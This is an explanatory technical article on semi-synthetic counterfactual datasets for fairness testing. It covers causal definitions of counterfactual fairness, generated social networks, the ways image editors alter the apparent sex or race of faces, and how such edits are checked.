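# Semi-synthetic counterfactual datasets for fairness testing: edited faces and generated social networks

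## What a counterfactual fairness test needs and why real data cannot supply it

A counterfactual fairness test checks whether a model's output for a person depends on that person's sex, race or a similar characteristic. The model might score loan applicants, recognise faces, or make predictions about social network users. The tester runs the model on the person as they are, then on a version of the same person in which the characteristic is different and everything it does not cause is unchanged. If the two outputs differ, the change in the characteristic caused the difference.

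Real data, such as photo archives and bank records, contain only the actual version of each person, so researchers create a second version with the attribute changed. For faces, they edit the apparent sex or race in a real photograph. For social networks, they use a program to generate people and friendships, then run it again with the same random numbers but a different value for the attribute.

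### Fairness between groups and fairness to one person

A sensitive attribute is a characteristic, such as sex, race or age, that a decision should not depend on and that the law often protects. *Fairness in Graph Mining* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2022), a survey of fairness methods for network data, also includes features that people would rather not share online, such as occupation. In a photograph, the sensitive attribute can only be what a viewer perceives the person's sex or race to be.

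Write S for the attribute, with values 0 and 1, X for the person's other features, Y for the true outcome and Ŷ for the model's prediction. Group fairness means that outcomes or error rates are equal across groups in the observed data. One version is demographic parity:

P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 1)

If a bank's model approves 60% of men and 45% of women, it misses demographic parity by 15 points. Equalized odds is a condition on errors:

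P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

Both groups must have the same approval rate among people who would repay (the true positive rate) and the same approval rate among people who would default (the false positive rate). An auditor can calculate both rates from ordinary records, which is much of their appeal.

The records themselves can be biased, though. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, give the example of a city that predicts crime from arrest data. If the police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily and the neighbourhoods are racially segregated, the label Y records who was caught rather than who committed a crime. Equalized odds would only equalize error rates measured against that biased label.

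Their alternative concerns one individual at a time. A predictor is counterfactually fair if, for a person with features x and attribute s,

P(Ŷ<sub>S←s</sub>(U) = y | X = x, S = s) = P(Ŷ<sub>S←s′</sub>(U) = y | X = x, S = s)

for every prediction y and every other value s′ that the attribute can take. U stands for the background causes, the things about the person that neither the attribute nor any other recorded variable brings about. The arrow in the subscript means "with the attribute set to". Both sides have the same evidence after the bar, namely the actual person, so the comparison is between two versions of one individual and never between two individuals.

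The formula does not account for accuracy. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) note in *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions* that a model giving everyone the same answer satisfies the formula but is useless.

### How to compute a counterfactual

Saying what X would have been requires some theory of what produces X. In this literature the theory is a structural causal model, a set of equations that computes each variable from its causes and a random noise term. Kusner and colleagues take the idea from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. All the randomness sits in the noise. Once the noise has a value the equations fix everything else, and that is why one can rerun them with a single thing altered. The calculation has three steps:

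1. Infer the noise. Work out which values of U are compatible with what the data show about this person. (Pearl's name for this is abduction.)
2. Set the attribute. Replace whatever equation produced S with the new value.
3. Recompute. Run the remaining equations forward with the same noise.

Suppose x = 2s + u, where x is a test score, s is the sensitive attribute, and u is everything else that goes into the score. Being in group 1 adds two points, perhaps because of better coaching. Someone with s = 1 and x = 5 must have u = 3. If s were 0 and u stayed at 3, the score would be 3. A school that admits applicants with scores of 4 or above would admit the actual person and reject the counterfactual one. The school's rule is therefore unfair under the definition, even though it does not use s.

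A simpler test would flip s in the data table and leave the rest of the row unchanged. The score stays at 5, so the school admits both versions and the test finds nothing wrong. The test also makes the opposite error, flagging a fair rule that admits applicants if x − 2s is at least 4.

| Admission rule | Actual person (s = 1, x = 5) | Only s flipped (s = 0, x = 5) | Counterfactual (s = 0, x = 3) |
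|---|---|---|---|
| x ≥ 4 | admit | admit | reject |
| x − 2s ≥ 4 | reject | admit | reject |

The second rule is counterfactually fair because x − 2s equals u, which the attribute does not affect. A test that flips s but leaves x unchanged would pass the unfair rule and fail the fair one.

A fair rule may need to use the sensitive attribute. Kusner and colleagues prove a general version of this point and illustrate it with car insurance. In their example, aggressive driving, U, causes both accidents and a preference for red cars. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars, but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. In linear form, X = αS + βU for the car and Y = γU for accidents, where S is race. An insurer that predicts accidents from the car alone charges that group more without justification. If the insurer regresses accidents on both car and race, least squares puts a weight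 of γ/β on X and −αγ/β on S. The two race terms cancel, and the prediction is γU. Leaving the attribute out, a policy known as fairness through unawareness, can therefore introduce unfairness where there was none. This result depends on the causal model. If the attribute itself changes the outcome, for example because employers discriminate, the same regression is no longer counterfactually fair.

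The score equation also shows how a group statistic can miss effects on individuals. Let u take the values 0 to 5 equally often in both groups, and suppose that belonging to group 1 adds two points for half of all people and subtracts two for the other half. Under the rule x ≥ 4, a third of group 0 gets in. In group 1, two thirds of those who gain points get in and none of those who lose them do, so a third of group 1 gets in too. Demographic parity holds exactly, but changing s would reverse the decision for one person in three. Kusner and colleagues want a criterion that applies to individuals because strong discrimination in both directions can average out in this way.

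### Why records of real people are not enough

A medical researcher can never give the same patient both the drug and the placebo at the same moment, but a software auditor can run a model as often as they like. The auditor could get the counterfactual output just by running the model again, but real records don't contain the counterfactual input needed for that run.

Matching real people by score does not supply the counterfactual. A real person with s = 0 and the same score of 5 has u = 5, while the original person has u = 3 and gets the other two points from s. Kusner and colleagues warn against this comparison. A predictor that depends only on u is counterfactually fair, but it gives the matched pair different answers.

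Experiments come closer to a counterfactual test in a few settings. Researchers have sent out job applications with randomised names, and Kusner and colleagues interpret such studies as intervening on one aspect of race, how it is perceived. Editing a face works much like changing the name, because it alters what a viewer perceives but not the person's history. Zhou and colleagues write that counterfactual data are hard to get for most applications. For example, researchers cannot randomly assign a child's race and then measure the effect on exam results.

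The remaining option is to fit a causal model to the records and carry out the three steps with it. The obstacle is logical, and more data will not remove it, because two models can fit the data equally well and still give different counterfactuals. Suppose the earlier model, x = 2s + u with u equally likely to be anything from 0 to 5, has a rival in which x = u when s = 0 and x = 7 − u when s = 1. Both models produce scores of 0 to 5 in group 0 and 2 to 7 in group 1, all equally often. Even assigning s at random would not distinguish them. For a person with s = 1 and x = 7, the original model gives u = 5 and a counterfactual score of 5, which is an admission, while the rival gives u = 0 and a counterfactual score of 0, which is a rejection.

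Kusner and colleagues call structural equations "in general unfalsifiable", because infinitely many sets of them fit the same observable distribution. *Consistent End-to-End Estimation for Counterfactual Fairness* (Ma, Melnychuk and colleagues, 2023) shows that exactly two possibilities remain if the attribute acts through a single numerical feature, that feature rises or falls steadily with the noise, and there is no hidden confounding. Either the person keeps their rank when they move to the other group, or the rank is reversed, as in the rival equation above. Most people would find the first more believable, and they may well be right, but that judgement does not come from the data. Ma and colleagues train ten generators and penalise the predictor on whichever one makes it look least fair. They do not benchmark their method against others on real salary and recidivism records, because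 the true counterfactuals are unobservable.

### Kinds of data and grades of ground truth

A real dataset has one version of each person. A semi-synthetic dataset starts from real data and adds counterfactuals made by an editor or a fitted model. In a fully synthetic dataset, a generator produces both the originals and the counterfactuals. Not everyone uses the terms this way. Zhou and colleagues call their law-school data semi-synthetic, although a generative model trained on the real records produced the students, their noise terms and their counterfactuals. Under the stricter definitions used here, that dataset is fully synthetic.

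A more important difference is the basis for calling a counterfactual correct. A researcher who has the generator and has stored the noise can produce an exact counterfactual by changing the attribute and rerunning the program with the same noise, without inferring anything. However, that counterfactual describes an invented population, and a model's behaviour there may not carry over to a real one.

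No such equation exists for an edited photograph. The best available check is a panel of people who compare it with the original and judge whether the apparent sex has changed while the pose, expression and background have stayed the same. Researchers can measure how well the judges agree, but they cannot rule out that all of them missed a change in skin texture that a neural network picks up.

Sometimes the counterfactual is an assumption because it comes from a model fitted to real people. It is then only as accurate as the model's equations, and the rival-equation example shows that data can do little to confirm those. One dataset can include both exact and assumed counterfactuals. If a researcher fits a generator to a real friendship network, the counterfactuals are exact for the generated users but assumed for the real users whose data went into the fit.

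In every case, someone must also decide which other features should change with the attribute. For example, if a person's sex is changed, should their hairstyle or friends change too? *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) treats the choice of which counterfactual worlds to consider as one that must be made before the test, and people disagree about that choice.

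Tables of student records were a simpler precedent for edited faces and generated networks. Kusner and colleagues took a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools and assumed that grades and entrance scores depended on race, sex and a hidden variable called knowledge. They fitted that model and sampled students from it with their actual attributes and with altered ones. Ordinary predictors' outputs shifted when race changed but hardly moved when sex did. The second result depends on the fit, because the fitted model had very weak links from sex to grades and test scores. Ma and colleagues later simulated 101,570 law-school records, also to have true counterfactuals to score against.

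### Social networks and the call for benchmarks

A table like that has a handful of columns, and each can have its own equation, but social networks are harder. Researchers represent a network as a graph in which each person is a node with features such as age or occupation, and each friendship is an edge between two nodes. People who share an attribute tend to befriend each other, which is called homophily. For example, young people's friends are mostly young. A graph neural network predicts something about a node from its own features and those of its neighbours. In each layer, the model combines the current descriptions of a node's neighbours (by averaging them, for instance) and uses the result to update the node's own description. After two layers, a node's description includes some information about its friends' friends.

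With homophily, deleting the sensitive attribute from a person's record hides little. If three of someone's four friends belong to group 1, the average over the friends is 0.75, and the model can make a fair guess at the missing attribute. Guo, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Learning on Graphs*, add that the averaging worsens the problem by pulling the descriptions of same-group nodes together and pushing the two groups apart.

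In a network, a counterfactual also involves more than one person. If a user had been of the other sex, she might have had different friends, and those friends would then have had different neighbours. The definition of graph counterfactual fairness that Guo and colleagues adopt therefore requires the prediction for a node to be the same under any two assignments of the attribute to the whole network. A binary attribute can be assigned to 1,000 people in 2<sup>1000</sup> ways, so in practice researchers approximate. Many methods flip the attribute and leave the friendships unchanged. Guo and colleagues object that this is valid only if the attribute has no causal effect on the other features or on who knows whom, which is rarely true. This is the same mistake as in the table of admission rules, with friendships in place of the test score.

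The real networks that researchers use cannot show whether a model is counterfactually fair, because each has only one value of the sensitive attribute per user and one set of ties. Guo and colleagues list several of these networks, including two samples of more than 66,000 users each from Pokec, a Slovak social network, and a Facebook network of 4,132 people at a university in California.

The survey ends with a list of open problems, the first of which is the lack of benchmark datasets. It calls for synthetic or semi-synthetic data with ground truth for the counterfactual case, and suggests social networks in which every node also has the features and connections it would have had with its attribute flipped. The survey already describes one synthetic generator for fairness experiments on graphs, so the idea was not entirely new. Its model for semi-synthetic data is computer vision, where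 it says researchers use deepfake software to change the gender of a face and so obtain counterfactuals for fair face recognition. The only reference it gives for this is a general review of deepfake technology, and it cites no dataset of edited faces. It does not specify a method for graphs, and says that each application will need its own way of generating counterfactual nodes and edges.

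## How image editors change the apparent sex or race of a face

To make a counterfactual pair from a face, an editor must change the features that suggest the person's sex or race and leave the rest of the picture alone. Between about 2019 and 2023, researchers mostly used generative adversarial networks, which produce faces from lists of numbers. They have since moved to diffusion models and commercial image editors, which take a photograph and a written instruction. The task is hard because all these tools learn from photographs in which sex and race correlate with hair, make-up and clothing, so changing one tends to change the others.

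### Moving through a generator's latent space

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a pair of neural networks trained against each other. The generator turns z, a list of random numbers (often 512), into an image. The discriminator is trained to tell these images from real photographs. As both improve, the generator's images come to look like photographs. The possible values of z form the latent space, where a small step usually makes a small change to the face.

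None of the 512 numbers is a dial for sex, so a researcher has to find a direction in the space along which apparent sex changes. Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *InterFaceGAN*, did so in four steps:

1. Generate 500,000 faces from random vectors and keep the vectors.
2. Score each face with an attribute classifier. Theirs had learned from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with 40 labels per face. For each attribute, keep the 10,000 highest and 10,000 lowest scorers, because the classifier is unreliable on ambiguous faces.
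3. Fit a linear classifier to the vectors of those faces. It finds the flat boundary that best separates the two groups.
4. Take the vector n of length 1 at right angles to the boundary (its normal), compute z′ = z + αn, and run the generator on z′.

A positive α makes the face look more like one group and a negative α more like the other. The method assumes that a flat boundary separates the two groups in the space. On the first generator tested, the boundaries correctly sorted over 95% of the clear cases held back for checking, but the lower bound fell to 75% for the full set of faces, which included ambiguous ones.

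A year earlier, Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues had used directions of this kind to test a smile detector in *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias* (2019). They changed features such as beards, make-up and apparent age, but declined to edit the attribute that CelebA labels "Male". They argued that the labels treat gender as binary and visually obvious, and that celebrities show a narrow range of gender expression, so a "male" direction would change a set of features that one culture associates with men. Most later researchers did edit sex or gender.

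Errors in the second step's labels distort the fitted direction. If a classifier labels short-haired women as male, the "sex" direction will include hair length. In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) therefore paid people to label 5,000 generated faces. In *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*, Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023) used a classifier to label 100,000 faces and had people inspect the edited results instead.

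### Overlapping directions

Even with accurate labels, editing a face's apparent sex can also change its hair length. Suppose the latent space has only two dimensions. The direction for sex, pointing from male to female, is n₁ = (0.8, 0.6), and the direction for longer hair is n₂ = (0, 1). Moving 2 units along n₁ adds (1.6, 1.2) to z. This raises the sex score by 2, but it also raises the hair score, which is the second coordinate, by 1.2. The dot product of the two directions, 0.8 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, is the change in hair score per unit moved along n₁.

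Shen and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the part of the sex direction that lies along the hair direction:

n₁ − (n₁ᵀn₂)n₂ = (0.8, 0.6) − 0.6 × (0, 1) = (0.8, 0)

Moving a face along the new direction changes only the first coordinate, so the hair score does not change. The sex score now rises by only 0.8 per unit of distance, so the editor has to move the face 2.5 units instead of 2 to get the same change. The extra distance is a drawback because Shen and colleagues found that a face moved too far from the boundary no longer looks like the same person.

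Balakrishnan and colleagues made each direction perpendicular to the normals of all the other attributes they had labelled. Before the correction, shortening the hair also made faces look more masculine, but afterwards their examples no longer showed this effect. Their skin-colour direction hardly changed because it was already nearly perpendicular to the rest.

They call this a "first-order technique", meaning that it removes only the straight-line part of the overlap. Suppose that hair length in the generated picture is z₂ + 0.1z₁². A linear fit to faces spread evenly around zero still gives n₂ = (0, 1), since the squared term is the same on both sides. The corrected move from (0, 0) to (2.5, 0) then lengthens the hair by 0.1 × 2.5², or about 0.63. The uncorrected move would have lengthened it by about 1.46, so the correction removes a little over half of the unwanted change. A move a quarter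 as long would leave only a sixteenth of the error. The correction therefore works best for slight edits, and changing someone's apparent sex is a large one. Shen and colleagues used a face recognition model to compare five edits, and in two of the three latent spaces they tested, changing gender altered the person's identity more than changing pose, age, glasses or smile did. Some of that is probably unavoidable, since people recognise each other partly by apparent sex.

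Two of those three spaces belong to StyleGAN, a generator that first converts z into a second vector, w. Directions in the space of w are almost perpendicular without any correction, so there is almost nothing to subtract. Yet glasses still tended to appear when Shen and colleagues made a face older, so perpendicular directions evidently do not guarantee that features in the picture change independently.

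Researchers also cannot subtract the direction for an attribute they have not labelled. Balakrishnan and colleagues discovered only after collecting their labels that making dark-skinned men's faces look female tended to add earrings. Lengthening men's hair sometimes added a beard, even though they had labelled facial hair. They suggest that long-haired men in the training photographs tend to have beards. Shen and colleagues had already found that correlations between gender, age and glasses in the training photographs reappeared almost unchanged in the generated faces.

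### Getting a real photograph into the generator

The vector z is already known for a generated face, but to edit a photograph, a researcher first has to find a vector from which the generator produces something close to it. This step is called inversion. The researcher can adjust the vector repeatedly until the output matches the photograph, which took Shen and colleagues about three minutes per image. A separate network, called an encoder, can predict the vector in under a tenth of a second, but it preserved less of the person's identity and facial detail.

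Neither method reproduces the photograph exactly. StyleGAN's w has 512 numbers, and many real faces have no good match among the values used in training. At high resolution, the generator feeds the same w into 18 places. The usual remedy is to give each place its own vector, which provides 18 × 512 = 9,216 numbers to adjust. Tov, Alaluf and colleagues (2021) examined this remedy in *Designing an Encoder for StyleGAN Image Manipulation*. It improves the match to the photograph but makes edits worse, because the generator was not trained on such combinations.

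They demonstrated this with a generated picture of a car whose w they knew. They inverted the picture into the larger space, which produced a car that looked much the same, and applied identical edits to both versions. The edits warped the inverted car. As a compromise, their own encoder starts from a single shared vector and keeps the 18 versions close to it, which slightly reduces accuracy. *Pivotal Tuning for Latent-based Editing of Real Images* (2021) later eased the trade-off by slightly retraining the generator for each photograph.

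Inverting a photograph can slightly alter a cheekbone or smooth the background, and such changes matter in fairness testing. If a tester compares the original photograph with an edited reconstruction, a change in the model's output could come from the inversion or from the edit. The tester should instead compare the edited reconstruction with the unedited one. The unedited reconstruction is an example of a null edit, which means running a picture through the tool without changing the attribute. Denton and colleagues avoided the problem by testing on randomly generated faces and using their encoder only to find the directions.

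### Separating the attribute from the rest of the face

Another approach gives the network the attribute as a separate input. *Fader Networks* (2017) uses an encoder to compress a photograph x into a description E(x), and a decoder to reconstruct the photograph from E(x) and an attribute value a. During training, a classifier tries to predict a from E(x), and the training objective penalizes the encoder when the classifier succeeds. The encoder therefore learns to leave the attribute out of E(x), so the decoder has to get it from a. To edit a face, the user changes a, which can vary continuously, and runs the decoder again. Because the encoder computes E(x) directly, the user doesn't have to search for a latent vector.

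Joo and Kärkkäinen (2020), in *Gender Slopes*, adapted this design to test commercial image-labelling services. They preferred it to the method of Denton and colleagues because a GAN trained without labels mixes sex and race with other attributes in its latent space. For each photograph, they produced seven versions from masculine to feminine, or five along a racial scale. They set the edited attribute to values from −2 to 2, but the training data covered only −1 to 1, so faces outside that range are extrapolations.

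Even with labels, however, sex and race are not cleanly separated from other attributes. In celebrity photographs, long hair helps a classifier predict sex, so an encoder trained to hide sex may discard hair length too. If it does, the decoder has to restore the hair from the sex slider, and moving the slider changes both. Joo and Kärkkäinen took two precautions against such side effects. They gave the decoder more sliders for attributes such as smiling and age, and held those fixed while changing sex or race. They also used another network to locate the facial skin, and kept only the changes inside it, so that the hair and background came from the original photograph. The extra sliders work only for labelled attributes, while restricting changes to the skin preserves everything outside it but can leave a feminine face with a man's haircut.

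Holding other attributes fixed is the wrong thing to do if the sensitive attribute causes them. Dash, Balasubramanian and Sharma (2020), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers*, make this objection to both Denton and colleagues and Joo and Kärkkäinen. Their alternative, ImageCFGen, attaches a structural causal model to the generator. The user supplies a graph of which attributes cause which, for example that youth affects grey hair, and the program estimates the equations from labelled data. Editing a photograph x with attributes a then follows the three steps of a counterfactual calculation:

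1. Infer the noise. The encoder computes z = E(x, a), which stands for everything in the picture that the labels leave out.
2. Set the attribute. Change "young" to "not young", then use the fitted equations to update grey hair and anything else downstream. Call the new list of attributes a<sub>c</sub>.
3. Recompute. The generator produces the counterfactual picture G(z, a<sub>c</sub>).

When ageing a face, a Fader-type editor with hair colour held fixed would keep the hair dark, while ImageCFGen may turn it grey. Which picture is right depends on the assumed causal graph. Dash and colleagues acknowledge that rival equations can fit the same data, as in the test-score example, so they assume that the true equations belong to a restricted class in which the data can identify them. Their reconstructions are also imperfect, so they compare the classifier's output on the counterfactual with its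 output on the reconstruction rather than on the original photo.

Tan, Rajanala and colleagues (2026), in *Facial Counterfactual Generation via Causal Mask-Guided Editing*, try to avoid assuming a causal graph by inferring one from CelebA's labels, testing which attributes remain statistically related once others are known. A diffusion model then repaints only the regions that belong to the direct causes of the target attribute. In the usual counterfactual calculation, by contrast, setting an attribute leaves its causes alone and changes its effects. Tan and colleagues describe their method as "causally-constrained editing" and distinguish it from formal counterfactual inference on pixels. The method may well keep an edit local, but that does not make the result a counterfactual in Kusner and colleagues' sense.

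### Editing by written instruction

Diffusion models have largely replaced GANs for making these datasets. A diffusion model is trained to predict the noise added to images. To make a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step, guided by a text description. *InstructPix2Pix* (Brooks, Holynski and Efros, 2022) turned such a model into an editor that takes any photograph and an instruction such as "Turn him into a cyborg!" The editor needs no inversion and no labelled faces for each new attribute.

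Training the editor required far more before-and-after pictures than existed, so Brooks and colleagues generated them. They wrote 700 examples of a caption, an instruction and the caption after the edit, and trained the language model GPT-3 on these to produce more than 450,000 others. They then used Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, to generate a picture from each caption. Because similar captions normally produce quite different pictures, they started both pictures from the same random noise and made the second reuse some of the first one's attention weights, which link words to parts of the image. They generated 100 candidate pairs of pictures for each pair of captions and used an automatic measure to select those in which the change in the picture matched the change in the text. Finally, they trained the editor to produce the second picture from the first picture and the instruction.

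Each training pair is generated from stored noise, much like a counterfactual from a structural causal model. A user's own photograph has no stored noise, so the editor infers what should stay the same from its training examples.

Two numbers control how it strikes that balance. At each step the model makes three noise predictions: e(∅, ∅) with neither the photograph nor the instruction, e(I, ∅) with the photograph alone, and e(I, T) with both. It combines them as follows:

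ẽ = e(∅, ∅) + s<sub>I</sub> [e(I, ∅) − e(∅, ∅)] + s<sub>T</sub> [e(I, T) − e(I, ∅)]

The first bracket is the difference made by the photograph, and the second is the further difference made by the instruction. If both strengths equal 1, the formula reduces to e(I, T). Suppose that, for one number in the image's encoding, the three predictions are 0, 1 and 1.2. With s<sub>I</sub> = 1.2 and s<sub>T</sub> = 7.5, the result is 1.2 + 1.5 = 2.7. The instruction made a difference of only 0.2 before amplification, but it now contributes 1.5, compared with 1.2 from the photograph.

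Raising s<sub>T</sub> makes the edit stronger, and raising s<sub>I</sub> keeps more of the photograph's layout. Brooks and colleagues usually got the best results with s<sub>T</sub> between 5 and 10 and s<sub>I</sub> between 1 and 1.5, but they found no setting that suited every picture and adjusted both numbers image by image. Adjusting them this way when making a fairness dataset can affect the test. If women's faces needed a stronger setting than men's to convince viewers, female-to-male and male-to-female edits would change the rest of the picture by different amounts.

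The editor sometimes changes far more than the instruction asks for, or fails to confine a change to the right object. It also reproduces associations from its training data. When Brooks and colleagues asked it to make people look like flight attendants or doctors, the results reflected correlations between profession and gender. For the same reason, an instruction to change someone's sex could also add cues about occupation.

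Jung, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, used InstructPix2Pix to change the apparent sex of people in two standard face collections, CelebA and LFW. They rejected earlier editors based on GANs and similar networks because these produced poor images and unintended changes. But InstructPix2Pix had a persistent tendency to remove make-up when it altered feminine features. Most feminine-looking faces in both collections have make-up on, and rejecting every edit that removed it would have discarded otherwise acceptable pairs of original and edited faces. Jung and colleagues therefore told their human checkers to allow changes in make-up, while noting that it is not a sex characteristic. If a classifier gives different answers for the two faces in a pair, the change in make-up may be the cause.

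### Repainting only the skin

A written instruction applies to the whole picture, but inpainting models redraw only the area under a mask and fit it to the surroundings. Earlier researchers who edited people this way usually masked the whole person, so the clothes changed along with the face. When a model generates the entire picture, even more can change. In one such set, the picture for "tattoo" shows a shirtless man, and the one for "old" is a black-and-white photograph.

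Sirotkin, Escudero-Viñolo and colleagues (2024), in *Pinpoint Counterfactuals*, restrict the mask to visible skin. One network marks the pixels that belong to people, and another marks skin. They describe the final mask as the intersection of the two, but their formula uses the union sign, which would also include clothing. They widen the mask slightly to allow for errors at the edges, then give it to the inpainting model BrushNet with the photograph and a prompt of the form "A photo of a woman". They keep the prompt short because extra words could trigger the model's stereotypes. Hair, clothes and background stay unchanged, including any cues to sex they carry.

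Sirotkin and colleagues repaint every photograph twice, once as a man and once as a woman, so both versions contain traces of the editor. However, each repainting starts from a different random seed, so the two versions differ by chance as well as because of the word in the prompt. A tester would need several repaintings of each to tell the two effects apart. Using the same seed for both would be closer to the stored-noise approach.

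The repainted pictures score 17.0 against real photographs on a common measure of the distance between two sets of images, where lower means closer. Pictures generated entirely by Stable Diffusion score 32.6, and the set with the shirtless man scores 54.9. Much of the repainted pictures' advantage is due to most of each picture still being the real photograph. On a newer measure in the same comparison, the pictures generated entirely by Stable Diffusion are closer to real photographs than the repainted ones.

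### General-purpose editors

In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) edited faces with a commercial image model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image (also known as Nano Banana Pro). They selected eight photographs for each of six occupations and had the model redraw every face as each combination of five races and two genders. They used the same prompt each time, instructing the model to preserve the background, framing, pose, clothing, expression and approximate age. The prompt allowed small changes to hair or accessories only where the result would otherwise look implausible.

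The method requires no labels, training or mask, and the photographs can show people at work in ordinary surroundings. But a general-purpose model redraws the picture and may alter the clothing even when instructed to keep it the same, whereas a mask can block changes to the pixels outside it. The results therefore need checking. The company that owns the model can also change or withdraw it, which makes the dataset hard to rebuild. Chen and colleagues repeated one of their tasks with other editors and found broadly similar patterns, so their findings on that task do not seem to depend on this particular model.

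### Starting from real photographs or generated faces

Researchers using any of these editors also have to choose whose faces to edit. The main datasets use different source images and vary enormously in size.

| Dataset makers | Starting pictures | Editor | Pictures or pairs produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joo and Kärkkäinen | 64,500 photographs from web searches for occupations | Fader-type network | more than 300,000 pictures |
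| Balakrishnan and colleagues | 1,000 random StyleGAN2 faces | latent directions | 8,000 pictures |
| Liang and colleagues | 100 random faces from EG3D, a 3D-aware GAN | latent directions | 10,200 pictures |
| Sirotkin and colleagues | 606,041 captioned web photographs | inpainting of skin | 1,212,082 pictures |
| Jung and colleagues | test photographs from CelebA and LFW | InstructPix2Pix | 1,352 pairs before filtering |
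| Chen and colleagues | 48 photographs of people at work | Gemini 3 Pro Image | 480 pictures |

The best reason to generate faces is that the dataset can be balanced. Balakrishnan and colleagues found very few men with long hair and almost no light-skinned women with short hair in a well-known test set of parliamentarians' portraits, so error rates for those groups are close to meaningless. A generator let them produce all eight combinations of light or dark skin, short or longer hair, and male or female appearance from each starting point. Liang and colleagues could also set the angle of the head directly, because their generator models the face in three dimensions.

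Generated faces also spare researchers from collecting photographs of identifiable people without their consent. This privacy benefit covers only the test images, since StyleGAN2 was trained on photographs that people had posted on Flickr. The model also tends to produce white faces unless someone steers it toward other groups, and it is hard to list the kinds of face it cannot make.

A generated face doesn't depict a real person, so there is no record of sex or race to check it against. Balakrishnan and colleagues use the judgement of human viewers as the correct answer. In one example, the program was meant to produce a woman's face but viewers saw a man, so the researchers recorded the face as a man's. This makes the test less dependent on a perfect generator, but limits it to attributes that viewers can judge and have been asked about.

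The argument for editing photographs rather than synthetic faces is that deployed systems process photographs. Jung and colleagues object to Liang and colleagues' dataset because a model may behave differently on synthetic faces than on real ones. They edited the test photographs of existing benchmarks, so they could measure the flip rate (the share of pairs on which the prediction changes) on the edited pairs and equalized odds on the original test set. Photographs also include the desks, uniforms and hospital corridors that an image-labelling service uses. Joo and Kärkkäinen note that headshots against a white background yield few labels to compare.

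If the tester compares an edited photograph with the untouched original, any traces of the editor appear in only one of them, and a model that reacts to those traces will look biased. Sirotkin and colleagues and Chen and colleagues reduce this risk by comparing edited versions with each other. Some risk remains, since redrawing a woman as a woman probably changes less than redrawing her as a man. With generated faces, both pictures come from the same generator, and the researcher has the exact latent vector z behind each one. The pair is still not an exact counterfactual, because the generator has no equation for sex and the researcher changes it by moving z along a direction that someone fitted to labels.

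## How edited faces are checked and filtered

Nobody has the true counterfactual of a photograph, so researchers check edited faces for properties that a good edit must have and discard the pairs that lack them. Ramesh, Hooda and colleagues (2026), in *Counterface*, set three requirements, which they take from earlier work on counterfactual examples:

- Validity: the edited face looks natural and still looks like the same person.
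- Correctness: the intended attribute has changed.
- Specificity: no other attribute has changed, except where the edit makes that unavoidable, as when a face mask hides a smile.

To test validity, people or programs look for distortions and judge whether both pictures show the same person. To test correctness, they only need to check whether the intended attribute changed. Specificity is harder to test because they have to list the other attributes and compare each one in both pictures. An attribute missing from the list can change without anyone noticing. The requirements also conflict. A very slight edit looks natural but doesn't change the person's sex. An edit strong enough to change the sex may also change the hair.

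### Null edits and round trips

Some checks score the editor as a whole. *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* (Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) derives three such scores from axioms that hold in every causal model. In these scores, f(x, a, a\*) is the picture an editor makes from photograph x when the attributes change from a to a\*, and d is the distance between two pictures, such as the average difference between their pixels.

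- Composition is d(x, f(x, a, a)), the distance between the photograph and its null edit.
- Reversibility is d(x, f(f(x, a, a\*), a\*, a)), the distance between the photograph and the result of a round trip. The tester makes a man look like a woman, edits the result back, and compares it with the original photograph.
- Effectiveness is the agreement between the requested attributes a\* and the attributes that a classifier detects in f(x, a, a\*).

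Repeating the null edit makes small damage easier to see. Monteiro and colleagues tried this on coloured handwritten digits with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a short code and reconstructs it. The distance from the original was 6.0 after one null edit and 17.4 after ten. The distance was 19.0 for a version of the network that ignored the input picture and drew a random digit with the right attributes, so ten null edits had erased most of what was particular to the original.

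A good score on one or two of these measures can be misleading. Monteiro and colleagues included an editor that returns every picture unchanged, which scores perfectly on composition and reversibility but is useless. The table compares it with the random-digit editor and with a hypothetical editor that always adds earrings when it makes a face look female and removes them when it makes a face look male.

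| Editor | Null edit | Round trip | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the picture unchanged | pass | pass | fail |
| Draws a random face of the requested sex | fail | fail | pass |
| Changes the sex and the earrings together | pass | pass | pass |

The earring editor passes every axiom test. A null edit leaves earrings unchanged, and a round trip adds them to a man's face and then removes them. The axioms hold in every causal model, including one in which being female causes people to wear earrings, so they cannot exclude such an editor. Only a specificity check that includes earrings would rule it out.

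Most editors that do better on one score do worse on another. Monteiro and colleagues edited smiles in celebrity photographs with a network that represents each face as 42 layers of code. When they inferred all 42 layers from the photograph, a null edit, which is meant to change nothing, stayed close to the original (a distance of 3.7), but the classifier's F1 score, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1, was only 0.85. Inferring eight layers raised the F1 score to 0.93 but also raised the distance to 20.9. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) concludes that the three scores can't be used to determine which editor is best unless one editor does best on all three.

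The choice of distance measure also matters. In *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation*, Melistas, Spyrou and colleagues (2024) compared three editors that changed age, sex, beard and baldness in small CelebA pictures: a plain variational autoencoder, a version with many layers of latent variables, and the GAN design of Dash and colleagues. After one null edit, which requests no change, the average pixel distances were almost the same, between 121 and 128. Melistas and colleagues therefore added LPIPS, which compares the features that an image-recognition network extracts from each picture. LPIPS agreed better with what they saw.

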